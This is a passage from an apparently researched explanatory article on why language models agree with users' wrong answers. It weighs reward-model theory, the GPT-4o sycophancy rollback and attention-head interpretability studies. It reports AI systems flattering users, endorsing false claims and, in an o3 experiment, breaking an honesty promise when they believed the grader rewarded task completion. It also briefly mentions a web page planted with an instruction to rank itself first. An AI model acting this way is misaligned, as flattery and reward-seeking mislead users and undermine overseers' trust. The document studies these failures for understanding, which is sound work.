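taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. If the raters' choices really have the assumed form, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when B is positive. With σ as F, the reward gap of 0.5 in the example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing reply only 62% of the time. Using the 56% from Sharma and colleagues instead gives a gap of about 0.24, which would still double agreement from 20% to about 40%.

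B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons. But B is about −0.09, so agreement earns less reward on average than correction, and very weak optimisation would reduce agreement slightly. With β at 4, as in the earlier example, the odds of agreement would instead rise about 4.6-fold, because training would make the tenth reply very rare and favour the other nine. Theorem 5 covers choices that don't quite fit the assumed form. With σ as F, the average reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. A sixth theorem gives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the increase.

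These results describe an ideal case with unlimited preference data, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution. To test whether real reward models score agreement higher, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Tone may explain some of that gap, because the instructions that produced agreement probably also produced more encouraging prose.

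They then applied best-of-N sampling to a supervised fine-tuned model. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others, as the theorem predicts. But they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the replies, so the test mainly confirms the arithmetic. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, though this compares only one pair of models.

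On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correcting the user, and the net effect of training depends on the mix of prompts. That may be why Sharma and colleagues found no uniform trend in sycophancy. Using the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies made answers less sycophantic on two measures, but reinforcement learning made Claude 2 tailor its feedback to users more and repeat their mistakes more.

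Newer reward models still have the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions where each model gave the correct answer the highest score. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it on 24% to 63% of these questions, with 31% for the model that then led a standard benchmark. Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting a single direction from the models' internal activity, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without drawbacks such as less agreement with right ones.

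### Why copying and approval can multiply

In the formula, reward only changes the weight of replies the starting model already produces. If that model never endorsed a false claim, no reward could make it start. If it did so 1% of the time, multiplying the weight of those replies by e² would raise the rate to only about 7%. Preference training therefore amplifies an existing tendency, which could come from copying.

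A copying boost of k also multiplies the odds of the user's answer by k, so the two effects compound. Suppose a model would give a particular wrong answer 3% of the time without prompting from the user. If the user endorses that answer and copying multiplies its odds by 8, the model would give it about 20% of the time. A reward factor of e² without copying would raise the rate to about 19%, and both together would raise it to about 65%. Removing either effect would then eliminate most of the sycophancy, so it makes little sense to ask what share is due to each.

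The formula understates what training can do because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding agreement with valid claims could therefore also increase agreement with invalid ones, and on prompts where the starting model rarely agreed. The approval-seeking account is strongest if this happens, because preference training could then create sycophancy where copying had produced very little.

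### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product followed a change in reward. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

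OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

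The tests before release didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released the update. Those signals are themselves evidence that users approved of a model that turned out to be too agreeable.

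OpenAI describes such updates as new post-training, so copying circuits from pre-training are an unlikely cause of such a sudden change. The phrase "holding sycophancy in check" also fits the idea that the tendency already existed and that reward can strengthen or suppress it. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the thumbs signal. It also noted that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, and memory could strengthen copying too, because it gives the model more information about the user.

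### A habit of agreeing or a goal of winning approval

"Approval-seeking" suggests that the model has approval as a goal. Cotra's original description, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), was of people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". A model with that goal would say whatever it expected to please the user, so it would disagree with a user who enjoys being challenged. Training could also produce something simpler, a habit of agreeing in situations like those where agreement was rewarded.

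In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. To test this, they fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about the grader, then compare how the copies behave.

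Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking its promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce behaviour that depends on beliefs about reward, at least in coding tasks. The researchers limit their claims to the tasks they tested and suggest that in ordinary chat the same model might rely on simpler heuristics about user satisfaction.

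The equivalent test for sycophancy would teach one copy of a model that graders reward correcting users and another that they reward agreeing with them, then compare how often each copy agrees with a user's wrong answer. The copies would differ greatly if the model agrees to win the grader's approval, but little or not at all if it agrees out of habit. The same method could test for a goal of pleasing users. When Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained a model to please users, the method correctly identified users as the ones it aimed to please, but they measured its choices of Python coding style, not its agreement with false claims.

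The evidence so far supports a learned habit of agreeing, which is enough to explain the preference data, the amplification theorems and the GPT-4o episode. In the reweighting formula, reward affects which replies become more likely during training, but the finished model need not represent reward.

### Predictions of the approval-seeking account

If agreement is learned approval-seeking, it should increase during preference training, and most on prompts where the reward favours it. Two copies of a model trained on different rewards should also differ in sycophancy, even if their copying circuits are equally strong. However, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) attributes most sycophancy in several open models to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), agreement more than doubled during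 one model's preference stage, but mostly because of training pairs that did not come from judged preferences. So a rise at that stage is good evidence for this account only if the data reward agreement.

If training rewarded replies that suited the person in the conversation, the model should also be influenced more by "I believe the answer is (B)" than by "My neighbour believes the answer is (B)". This prediction depends on why raters favoured agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that some raters may prefer replies that match their own beliefs. They conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies. If raters' own beliefs were the main source of the bias, the model would learn to endorse common misconceptions more readily than unusual ones, and it might matter little whose belief the prompt states.

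Finally, if agreement is learned approval-seeking, it should occur even when the prompt contains nothing to copy. The model should give way to "Are you sure?" and side with a user who only describes the wrong answer. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave more positive feedback on poems, arguments and maths solutions when users said they had written them, although this gave the assistants no praise to repeat. Copying could explain this only in its broadest form, in which the model continues patterns from its training data. People are often kinder about a piece of writing when its author is present, and a model trained on their conversations might do the same. A base model should then be about as lenient towards authors, but if the approval-seeking account is right, most of the leniency should appear only after training on approval.

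## Whether the heads that carry a user's opinion are copying heads

If agreement is copying, the attention heads that move a user's opinion to the answer position should also copy text in general. Chen and colleagues tested this in three open models: the Llama model from the Helium example, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, and version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral AI.

### Finding the opinion heads

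The study started from 2,476 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, covering 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering. It left out subjects that need several steps of calculation, such as mathematics. For each model, the study kept the questions that the model was clearly able to answer but got wrong after at least one false opinion. If several opinions had that effect, it used the strongest. Because the model is sycophantic in every selected case, the experiments can show how it comes to agree with the user but not how often it does.

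Each question has the three versions described earlier: the plain prompt, the opinion prompt and the label-swapped prompt, in which B is correct and the user gives no opinion. A head that puts the chosen letter into the output should matter in both altered prompts, because the letter changes from D to B in both, while a head that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the opinion prompt.

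Patching the whole residual stream had shown that in Llama the opinion arrives around layer 12 and the model starts selecting its answer at layer 17. Chen and colleagues then patched one head at a time, replacing its output at the final position with its output from the plain prompt. They scored each head by the recovery measure described earlier, which they call the normalised logit difference. From layer 17 onwards, a head's score in the opinion prompt correlated strongly with its score in the label-swapped prompt (r = 0.85). These are the answer-selection heads, which help produce the answer whether or not the user has given an opinion. In the earlier layers the correlation was weak (r = 0.26), and a few heads, called the opinion heads, had a strong effect in the opinion prompt alone.

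In Llama, patching the four strongest opinion heads cut sycophancy from 100% of the selected cases to 13.5%, and patching more heads made little further difference. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of answer selection | 17 | 18 | 28 |
| Number of opinion heads patched | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Sycophancy remaining after patching (%) | 13.5 | 18.6 | 23.0 |
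| Most accuracy regained in the opinion prompt by zeroing one head (points) | 44 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| Most accuracy lost in the plain prompt by zeroing one head (points) | 6 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The last two rows come from ablation. Zeroing a single head in Llama restored the correct answer in up to 44% of the selected cases and did little harm to performance on plain questions.

Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the heads' outputs. In the opinion prompt, probes on an opinion head's output could predict which letter the user had endorsed, but were much worse at predicting which letter was correct. Probes on an answer-selection head's output could predict whichever letter the model was about to give.

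### Opinions that share no words with the answer

None of this rules out copying, because in the standard prompt the user writes the same letter that the model then gives. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 describe each wrong option in words that could complete the sentence "I believe the answer is". For example, it described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Each description had to fit only one option and could not include that option's letter or any content word from its text. A program checked for overlaps and sent descriptions back for up to two rewrites. If an overlap remained, the team dropped the question. The 7,428 descriptions had a median length of ten words, and 97.9% of them described what the option meant. The rest identified the option by its form, for example as the longest of several lists.

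The copying mechanisms described earlier should all fail on described opinions, but the models still agreed with them. In all three models, described opinions overturned correct answers more often than opinions that gave the letter. Both kinds of opinion also worked through much the same heads. In Llama, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same for both, and scores for the two kinds were closely correlated across all the early heads (r = 0.86). There are 544 heads in the layers before answer selection, so two unrelated sets of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average.

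Eight of the top ten heads were also the same when the questions were free-form trivia with no answer letters (r = 0.85), and when the user proposed a wrong answer only after the model had answered correctly (r = 0.73). Only content-free pushback relied on a largely different set of heads. Mistral and Gemma also used the same early heads for letters, trivia, second-turn opinions and descriptions.

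Token copying does not easily explain the effect of the described opinions. An induction head that matched "I believe the answer is" would make the next word in the user's sentence more likely, and that word is now "the". Contextual entrainment would make words such as "lightest" and "stars" more likely. Neither mechanism would favour B over the other three letters.

Copying probably explains the last step, in which the model produces the letter. "(B) Hydrogen" is still in the list of options, so a later head could copy the letter from there once the description has singled out Hydrogen, and the answer-selection heads do take the answer from somewhere in the prompt. But copying doesn't explain why the model settled on Hydrogen, because repeating tokens can't connect the description to the option.

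A better objection is that ten words about light elements and stars might make Hydrogen more probable by association, apart from any opinion they express. We could test this with a sentence that contains the same description but expresses no belief, such as "I've been reading about the lightest and most abundant element". Chen and colleagues report no such control.

### The induction scores

The team also checked whether the opinion heads meet the usual definition of an induction head. They fed each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and repeated this with 30 different sequences. If "nail" follows "cup" in the first copy, an induction head at the second "cup" should read from "nail". The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the right place:

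prefix matching = average of a(R + i, i + 1) over positions i in the sequence, with R = 50,

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. A head that always read from the right place would score 1, and one that never did would score 0.

The copying score measures what the head writes at that point. Multiplying its output by the unembedding vector for "nail" gives c, the amount that the head adds directly to the logit of "nail". The team compared c with the amounts that the head adds to 512 random tokens absent from the sequence:

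copying = (c − mean for the random tokens) / (standard deviation for the random tokens).

A head counted as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both scores. Seven of Llama's 1,024 heads qualified, along with 15 of Mistral's 1,024 and 5 of Gemma's 672. None of the opinion heads tested (ten in Llama and twenty in each of the other models) qualified.

This rules out the simplest version of the copying account, in which the opinion heads are mostly ordinary induction heads. It doesn't rule out much else, because so few heads qualified that two unrelated sets would rarely overlap (the expected overlap in Llama is 0.07 heads). The near-zero copying scores of all ten of Llama's opinion heads are more informative.

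But those low scores partly result from how the team chose the heads. The copying score detects only a direct effect on output tokens, and the opinion heads come from layers where the logit lens finds no answer yet. An early head that strongly raised the user's letter would probably have shown up in the logit lens. A head could still copy the letter in a form that later layers convert into output, which the copying score would miss.

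The prefix-matching results are more favourable to the copying account. Five of Mistral's twenty opinion heads and three of Gemma's passed that threshold, and about one in twenty would be expected to pass by chance. The numbers are small, and this kind of attention may just be more common in the layers where opinion heads occur. Still, some of these heads may find the user's opinion much as an induction head finds its match, but then write something other than the next token. They would then combine an induction-like QK circuit with a different OV circuit.

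Random tokens are also an odd test for heads that process opinions, because a head that copies only meaningful words would score badly on them.

### Induction over meanings

Feucht and colleagues found concept induction heads, which copy meaningful words. These heads are the best remaining candidate for a copying mechanism behind the opinion heads, but Chen and colleagues did not test for them.

Feucht and colleagues identified them by patching. They put a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string. At the end of the repeat, just before the word should appear again, they took each head's output and inserted it into a prompt whose first half held other tokens. The score is

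concept copying = average over words of [ P(c₂ with the patch) − P(c₂ without it) ],

where c₂ is the second token of the word. A head that raises c₂ before the model has produced even the first token is probably carrying the whole word.

Heads' scores on this measure were uncorrelated with their scores on token copying, and few heads ranked near the top on both. The opinion heads could therefore still be concept heads, even though they did poorly on random tokens. Concept heads also tend to occur in early to middle layers, where the opinion heads are. In one model, OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads had scored high on token copying earlier in training, so the two kinds of copying may be related.

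Concept induction could in principle handle described opinions too. If models assemble the meaning of a longer phrase at its last token, as they do for a single word, the vector at "stars" might represent hydrogen, and a concept head could carry that to the final position. Feucht and colleagues studied words rather than descriptions, so this remains an open question.

If a head's output carries the meaning of an answer, inserting that output into another prompt should carry the meaning over. Feucht and colleagues showed this with concept heads. They took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

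Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on opinion heads. They randomly paired unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion from the user. For example, if one user wrongly suggested Lima and the other question was about a composer, they inserted a head's output from the Lima prompt at the final position of the composer prompt and measured how much more probable "Lima" became. Answer-selection heads made it substantially more probable. Opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect in Llama, and they also had a much smaller effect than answer-selection heads in Mistral and Gemma.

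Chen and colleagues conclude that an opinion head mostly carries a pointer, something like "the answer this user named", which later layers use to look up the answer in the prompt. In the composer prompt, that pointer would lead to the other user's suggestion, not to Lima. This counts against concept induction, because a head that carried the meaning of "Lima" should have made Lima considerably more likely.

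I would put only moderate weight on the comparison.

Feucht and colleagues transplanted 80 heads at once in a different model, while Chen and colleagues transplanted one at a time. Answer-selection heads also have an advantage because they are closer to the output, whereas what an opinion head writes must pass through later layers that are also processing the second user's opinion. A fairer test would transplant a known concept head from the same layers as the opinion heads, in the same way. Nobody seems to have compared the two sets of heads directly.

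Pointers and content are also harder to tell apart in multiple-choice questions, because a letter such as "B" is both what the user wrote and a pointer to an option. The probes could decode the endorsed letter from the opinion heads' outputs across many questions, so those outputs must represent "B" in a similar way each time. This doesn't show whether the heads carry content or a pointer, so the evidence for pointers comes mainly from the trivia questions.

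### Entrainment heads and bare mentions

Niu and colleagues describe contextual entrainment as analogous to induction but distinct from it, so a head can fail the induction criteria and still be an entrainment head. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the opinion heads are entrainment heads either. The check would be easy because researchers have already searched for entrainment heads in models of the same size. By chance, about 0.8 of ten opinion heads would be in the general set of 80 that Zheng and Shi selected, so an overlap of four or five would be striking. Even with that much overlap, entrainment couldn't be all these heads do, since most also carry described opinions.

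Behavioural experiments suggest that mere mention matters a great deal when the user names a letter. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, inserted a single sentence before multiple-choice questions and measured its push, which is the amount by which it reduced the lead of the model's own answer over the named one:

push = [log p(own) − log p(named)] without the sentence − [log p(own) − log p(named)] with it.

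They tested 13 base and post-trained versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse any answer, but it pushed the models toward B at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer is B, and in some cases just as much. It pushed them between a third and three quarters as much as "I insist the answer is B", the strongest sentence. *Check My Work?* (2025), a study with simulated students, likewise found that answers generally became more probable when a student mentioned them, regardless of how plausible they were before. This is weaker evidence for copying, because a student who mentions an answer is usually also suggesting it.

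These results are compatible with the finding that four heads account for most of the agreement in Llama. An answer changes only when the total push toward B exceeds the correct answer's lead. Suppose that lead is 2, and the mention of B and the endorsement each take away 1.5. The model then answers B. Removing only the endorsement restores the correct answer, even though the mention contributed just as much. The fall to 13.5% therefore doesn't mean that the opinion heads supply 86.5% of the push.

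The opinion heads themselves may also carry part of the effect of mentioning B. The plain prompt lacks both the endorsement and the extra "(B)" found in the opinion prompt. Patching from a prompt that mentions B without endorsing it would isolate the endorsement. The described opinions never mention the letter, which avoids part of this problem, but they have the problem of association instead.

### Opinions that reject an answer

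A sentence such as "I don't think the answer is B" makes it easier to distinguish copying from agreement. Copying the letter B should make that answer more likely, while agreeing with the user should make it less likely.

Both effects could occur together. Suppose that mentioning B adds m to its log-odds whatever the user thinks of it, and that the user's stance adds e for an endorsement and subtracts e for a rejection. Then

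push of "the answer is B" = m + e,
push of "the answer is not B" = m − e.

Half the sum of the two pushes gives m, and half the difference gives e. If the pushes were 3 and 1, m would be 2 and e would be 1. In that case B would gain even when the user rejected it, although the model did respond to the user's stance. Pure copying would give two equal positive pushes, and pure agreement would give equal and opposite pushes. The calculation assumes that e is the same size for a rejection as for an endorsement, which may not be true.

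Few results can be put into these formulas. Yao and colleagues included six negated sentences, such as "I think the answer is not B", but do not report their effects separately. Sharma and colleagues had users say that they didn't think the correct answer was right. Copying the answer the user mentions should raise accuracy on that prompt, while agreeing with the user should lower it, but the text of their paper doesn't give the result. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) proposes a related sycophancy score, based on whether the model would still agree if the user's premise were the opposite. A brief search found no numerical result for a negated user opinion, so the test remains open.

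Models also often mishandle the word "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a negated question as to the original in 37% to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. A model that overlooked "not" in a user's opinion would seem to be copying when it was really agreeing with the opinion as it had misread it. If it did so half the time, the average push of a rejection would be m instead of m − e. Pushes of 3 and 1 would then fit m = 1 and e = 2, reversing the earlier conclusion about which effect is larger. Researchers would therefore need to check separately that the model interprets the negation correctly.

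A model may become more likely to repeat a word even when it registers the negation. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that telling models not to mention something could make them more likely to mention it. It traced this effect to a small number of middle-layer heads that amplify the forbidden word, while earlier layers suppress it. Copying would similarly make a model more likely to repeat an answer that the user rejects, but an instruction to avoid a word is different from an opinion about a fact.

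The wording of the test matters too. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Rewording the question alone could change how often a model relied on its own knowledge by as much as 95 percentage points. They also tried negated statements, but no user expresses an opinion in these prompts, so the prompts can test copying from context but not agreement. A convincing negation test would need to present a user's opinion in many wordings.

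### The missing ablation

The most direct test would be to switch off the known copying heads and see whether sycophancy falls. A brief search found no study that ablates induction heads or entrainment heads and then measures sycophancy.

Some studies come close to testing this. Liu and Chu switched off entrainment heads, but they measured the probability of a repeated sentence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) removed induction heads in order of their scores and compared this with removing random heads, but it studied in-context learning. Other studies selected heads for their effect on sycophancy. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), for example, picked out the 64 heads that most affected whether a model apologised or stood its ground after a challenge, then tested them by ablation. This method shows where sycophancy happens, but not whether those heads also copy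 ordinary text.

Shapira and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that sycophancy can be reduced without much damage to general copying. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they zeroed 1,000 individual weights that supported sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell, but the models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt almost as well as before. That task requires a model to find the right label among earlier examples and repeat it, so damage to general copying should have made it harder. However, the researchers deliberately spared weights that mattered for ordinary answers and instructions, so they may have spared copying circuits that sycophancy also uses.

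The missing experiment would have to remove many heads at once, because a null result from removing one or two would be weak evidence. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that removing a single induction head usually had almost no effect, because the others made up for it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which ablated heads one by one and in groups, found similar backups among heads involved in sycophancy.

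Removing dozens of copying heads could also make the model worse at answering questions, because it has to copy the letter of the correct answer from the prompt. Experimenters would have to check accuracy on plain and label-swapped questions, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. They should also test opinions that name the answer separately from opinions that only describe it. If copying drives agreement only when the user names the answer, removing the copying heads should reduce sycophancy much more for "I believe the answer is (B)" than for an opinion that describes hydrogen without naming it.

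## How the selected answer is copied to the output

Copying does occur at the end of the process, when the model turns the option it has selected into an answer. Researchers found this step in ordinary multiple-choice questions before anyone connected it with sycophancy. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues found "correct letter heads" in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. These heads read from the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. Other heads, called "content gatherers", read from the text of the right option and help the correct letter heads find its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports that, in one model, only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer noticeably affected any answer letter.

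*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the same step when a user argues for a wrong answer, which nobody did in the previous questions.

### Arguing for the wrong option

The experiment used 489 factual questions with four options each. For each question, nine short passages argued for the same wrong option, called the target. Three appealed to logic, three to credibility and three to emotion. The user said "let me make the case for the answer I believe", gave the passage, predicted that the model would agree, and then listed the options. In the neutral version, the user claimed to have no preferred answer. Both versions began with an instruction to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user.

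Sun and colleagues tested Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google), Qwen (Alibaba) and OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) models. They then patched one attention head at a time, at the final position, from the neutral run into the persuaded run. They used only cases where the passage had moved the model from the right option to the target and the chosen option had led by at least ten percentage points in both runs. In Llama, that left 277 cases from 64 questions.

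| | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-3 12B | OLMo-2 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that a passage changed to the target (%) | 42.5 | 30.2 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| Strongest head (layer, head) | 17, 24 | 29, 11 | 18, 19 | 24, 31 |
| Rise in the right option's probability when the head's whole output is restored (points) | 47.3 | 65.7 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| Rise when only its attention to the options is restored (points) | 42.1 | 56.9 | 27.1 | 28.2 |

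In Llama, head 24 of layer 17 had by far the largest effect, and the second-strongest head restored only 12 points. Qwen relied on two heads, which together restored about 80 points. These are answer-selection heads like those Chen and colleagues found from layer 17 onwards in a closely related Llama model.

### Evidence that the head copies

Sun and colleagues found that three directions accounted for 84.5% of the variation in the output of Llama's main head, and the fourth added only 1.9%. Within those three dimensions, the outputs formed four clusters, one for each answer, near the corners of a tetrahedron. When a passage succeeded, the output moved from the correct answer's corner to the target answer's corner.

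The shape is not very surprising, because the centres of four clusters always fit into three dimensions and a head that treated the options alike would space them evenly. The more informative result is that the rest of the head's output hardly mattered. Restoring only the three-dimensional part raised the right option's probability by 50.4 points, while restoring the rest of the output lowered it by 0.4.

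The head's OV circuit suggests that the head reaches the right corner by copying a result that was already there, rather than by weighing the options itself. The head reads mainly from the line break at the end of each option, where the vectors already fall into four clusters, one per option. Sun and colleagues passed each option's vectors through the OV circuit and compared the result with the head's usual output when the model chose that option. The cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction. An earlier version of the paper, which used different prompts, reported a similarity between 0.94 and 0.99.

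If the head only copies, a passage can change the answer by changing where the head reads. To test this, the team restored the head's attention weights over the list of options and left the information at those options as it was in the persuaded run. In Llama this recovered 42.1 points, compared with 47.3 from restoring the head's whole output. The share was lower in other models, about three quarters in OLMo, so changes in attention account for most but not all of the head's effect.

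Llama's main head copies a marker for an option, such as "the second one", that earlier layers stored at a line break, whereas an induction head copies a token. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes similar "select-and-copy" heads, which choose an option by its meaning rather than its place in the list. The choice of option depends on the QK circuit, and the OV circuit does the copying.

### A single feature that directs attention

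A head's QK circuit compares the final position with every earlier one in thousands of dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that one direction on each side was enough to approximate the result. If T is the final position and j is any position the head could read from, the attention score before the softmax is roughly

score(j) ≈ [ x(T) · u_q ] × γ × [ x(j) · u_k ],

where x is the residual stream as before, u_q and u_k are the two fitted directions and γ is a constant set by the model's weights. This is a rank-one approximation, because it replaces the full matrix W_QK with one built from a single pair of directions. The formula leaves out the model's adjustments for word position, which the researchers kept when they fitted the directions.

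The first two factors are the same for every j, so they affect only how strongly attention concentrates on the leading option. Which option leads depends on x(j) · u_k, which Sun and colleagues call the option-routing feature.

Suppose the feature is 1.0 at the right option, 0.2 at the target, and 0.1 and 0 at the other two, and that the shared factors multiply to 5. The scores are then 5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the softmax gives the right option about 96% of the attention among the four. If a passage raises the target's feature from 0.2 to 1.3, its score becomes 6.5. The target now gets about 81% of the attention and the right option 18%, although nothing at the right option has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

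The approximation worked well for Llama's main head on prompts not used to fit it. The position that the approximation ranked first received, on average, 0.6 percentage points less of the head's real attention than the position the head attended to most. For Gemma's head, the difference was 6.8 points.

The team also manipulated the feature to test whether it controls the head, which a good fit alone can't show. They removed it from the head's input at every position, then added it back at the end of one option picked in advance. With four options, the choice would match that option 25% of the time if the change had no effect. Adding the feature raised the match rate to 56% in Llama, 76% in Gemma, 88% in OLMo and 90% in Qwen, while random directions left it at about 25%. The feature can therefore direct the head. However, the team added it at a strength of eight standard deviations, well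 beyond its normal variation between options, so these figures don't measure how much of the head's ordinary behaviour it explains.

### How the passage changes the feature

The passage comes before the list of options, so attention heads in earlier layers can carry information from it to each option. To find those heads, Sun and colleagues wrote control passages that replaced the target's name with a vague phrase, such as changing "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" to "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept a control only if the model answered correctly after reading it. They then swapped the earlier heads' outputs at the option positions between the two versions.

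In each model, the team picked eight heads that read from the passage and affected the answer. In Llama, copying the outputs of all eight from the original run into the control run lowered the right option's probability by 60 percentage points, or 72% of the difference between the runs. In Gemma, this closed only 12% of the difference, although copying from the control run into the original run closed 63%. Much of the effect of these earlier layers disappeared when the team held the attention of the answer-selection heads fixed, as expected if the earlier heads work by changing where the later ones attend.

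While the model processed the text of an option, 29% of the eight heads' attention to the passage went to pieces of names, which made up only 5.5% of the passage's tokens. Copying could explain this, because a head that reads from an earlier "Christopher Columbus" while processing the option "Christopher Columbus" is matching repeated text, much as an induction head does. The control passages can't separate copying from persuasion, because removing the name also leaves the argument without a clear subject. A better control would name Columbus without recommending him as the answer. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option can push a model towards it, which suggests that such a passage would have some effect.

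Another test by Sun and colleagues limits how much name matching can explain. They replaced the target's name with a description that still identified it, such as "the Father of History" for "Herodotus". The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed to the target.

| | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-3 12B | OLMo-2 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage names the target | 42.5 | 30.2 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
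| Passage only describes the target | 30.7 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 21.0 |

Removing the name cut successful persuasion by 28% in Llama and 60% in Qwen. Matching names may matter a lot, though some of the drop could come from descriptions the models failed to understand. But a substantial effect remained in every model, and it worked through the same answer-selection heads. Llama's head 24 was again the strongest of the 1,024 heads. Restoring its output raised the right option's probability by 55 percentage points, and restoring only its attention to the options raised it by 51.

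Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect of wording. Opinions that described an answer overturned more answers than opinions that gave a letter. The two results are compatible. A description adds information about why an answer might be right, which a letter does not, and replacing a name inside an existing argument adds much less than a description does.

### The same copying produces right answers

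Answer-selection heads serve the same function when nobody is pushing a wrong answer. In the neutral runs, the output of Llama's head 24 lies near the corner for the correct option. Chen and colleagues' experiment with swapped letters also suggests this.

Sun and colleagues tested this further with BBQ, a benchmark in which a short text leaves a question open and a longer version settles it. A model should answer that the question can't be decided when given the short version, and change its answer when given the longer one. For each model, the team took 500 pairs where the model correctly changed its answer, then replaced one head's output on the short version with its output on the longer one.

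Head 24 was again the strongest in Llama, and on its own it produced the answer that the evidence supported in 44.6% of cases. Gemma's main head also ranked first, with 47.4%, and OLMo's ranked second, with 40.4%. Qwen's two heads ranked first and third but changed few answers, because the model initially favored "cannot be determined" very strongly. The heads that carry a user's false claim to the output therefore also carry changes of answer that the evidence justifies.

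The heads also respond to text from sources other than the user. In a separate test, where the user expressed no opinion, Llama had to choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained a planted instruction to rank it first. Head 24 was again the strongest.

The head copies whichever answer it attends to, Helium or Hydrogen, so copying at this stage can't by itself explain why a wrong answer replaces a right one. Switching off the copying would remove correct answers along with sycophantic ones. The explanation has to come from whatever directs the head's attention, which is also the part that Sun and colleagues altered when they trained a correction to make the models harder to persuade.

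The model's own judgement of the options normally seems to direct this copying. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied two small models on school science questions without any persuasion. Probes could detect from the line break after an option whether that option was correct. Soon after the last option, they could also predict which one the model would choose. When the letters were shuffled, probes at that point still identified the chosen option's place in the list but not its letter, which became readable only near the answer. So these models appear to choose an option first and find its letter later.

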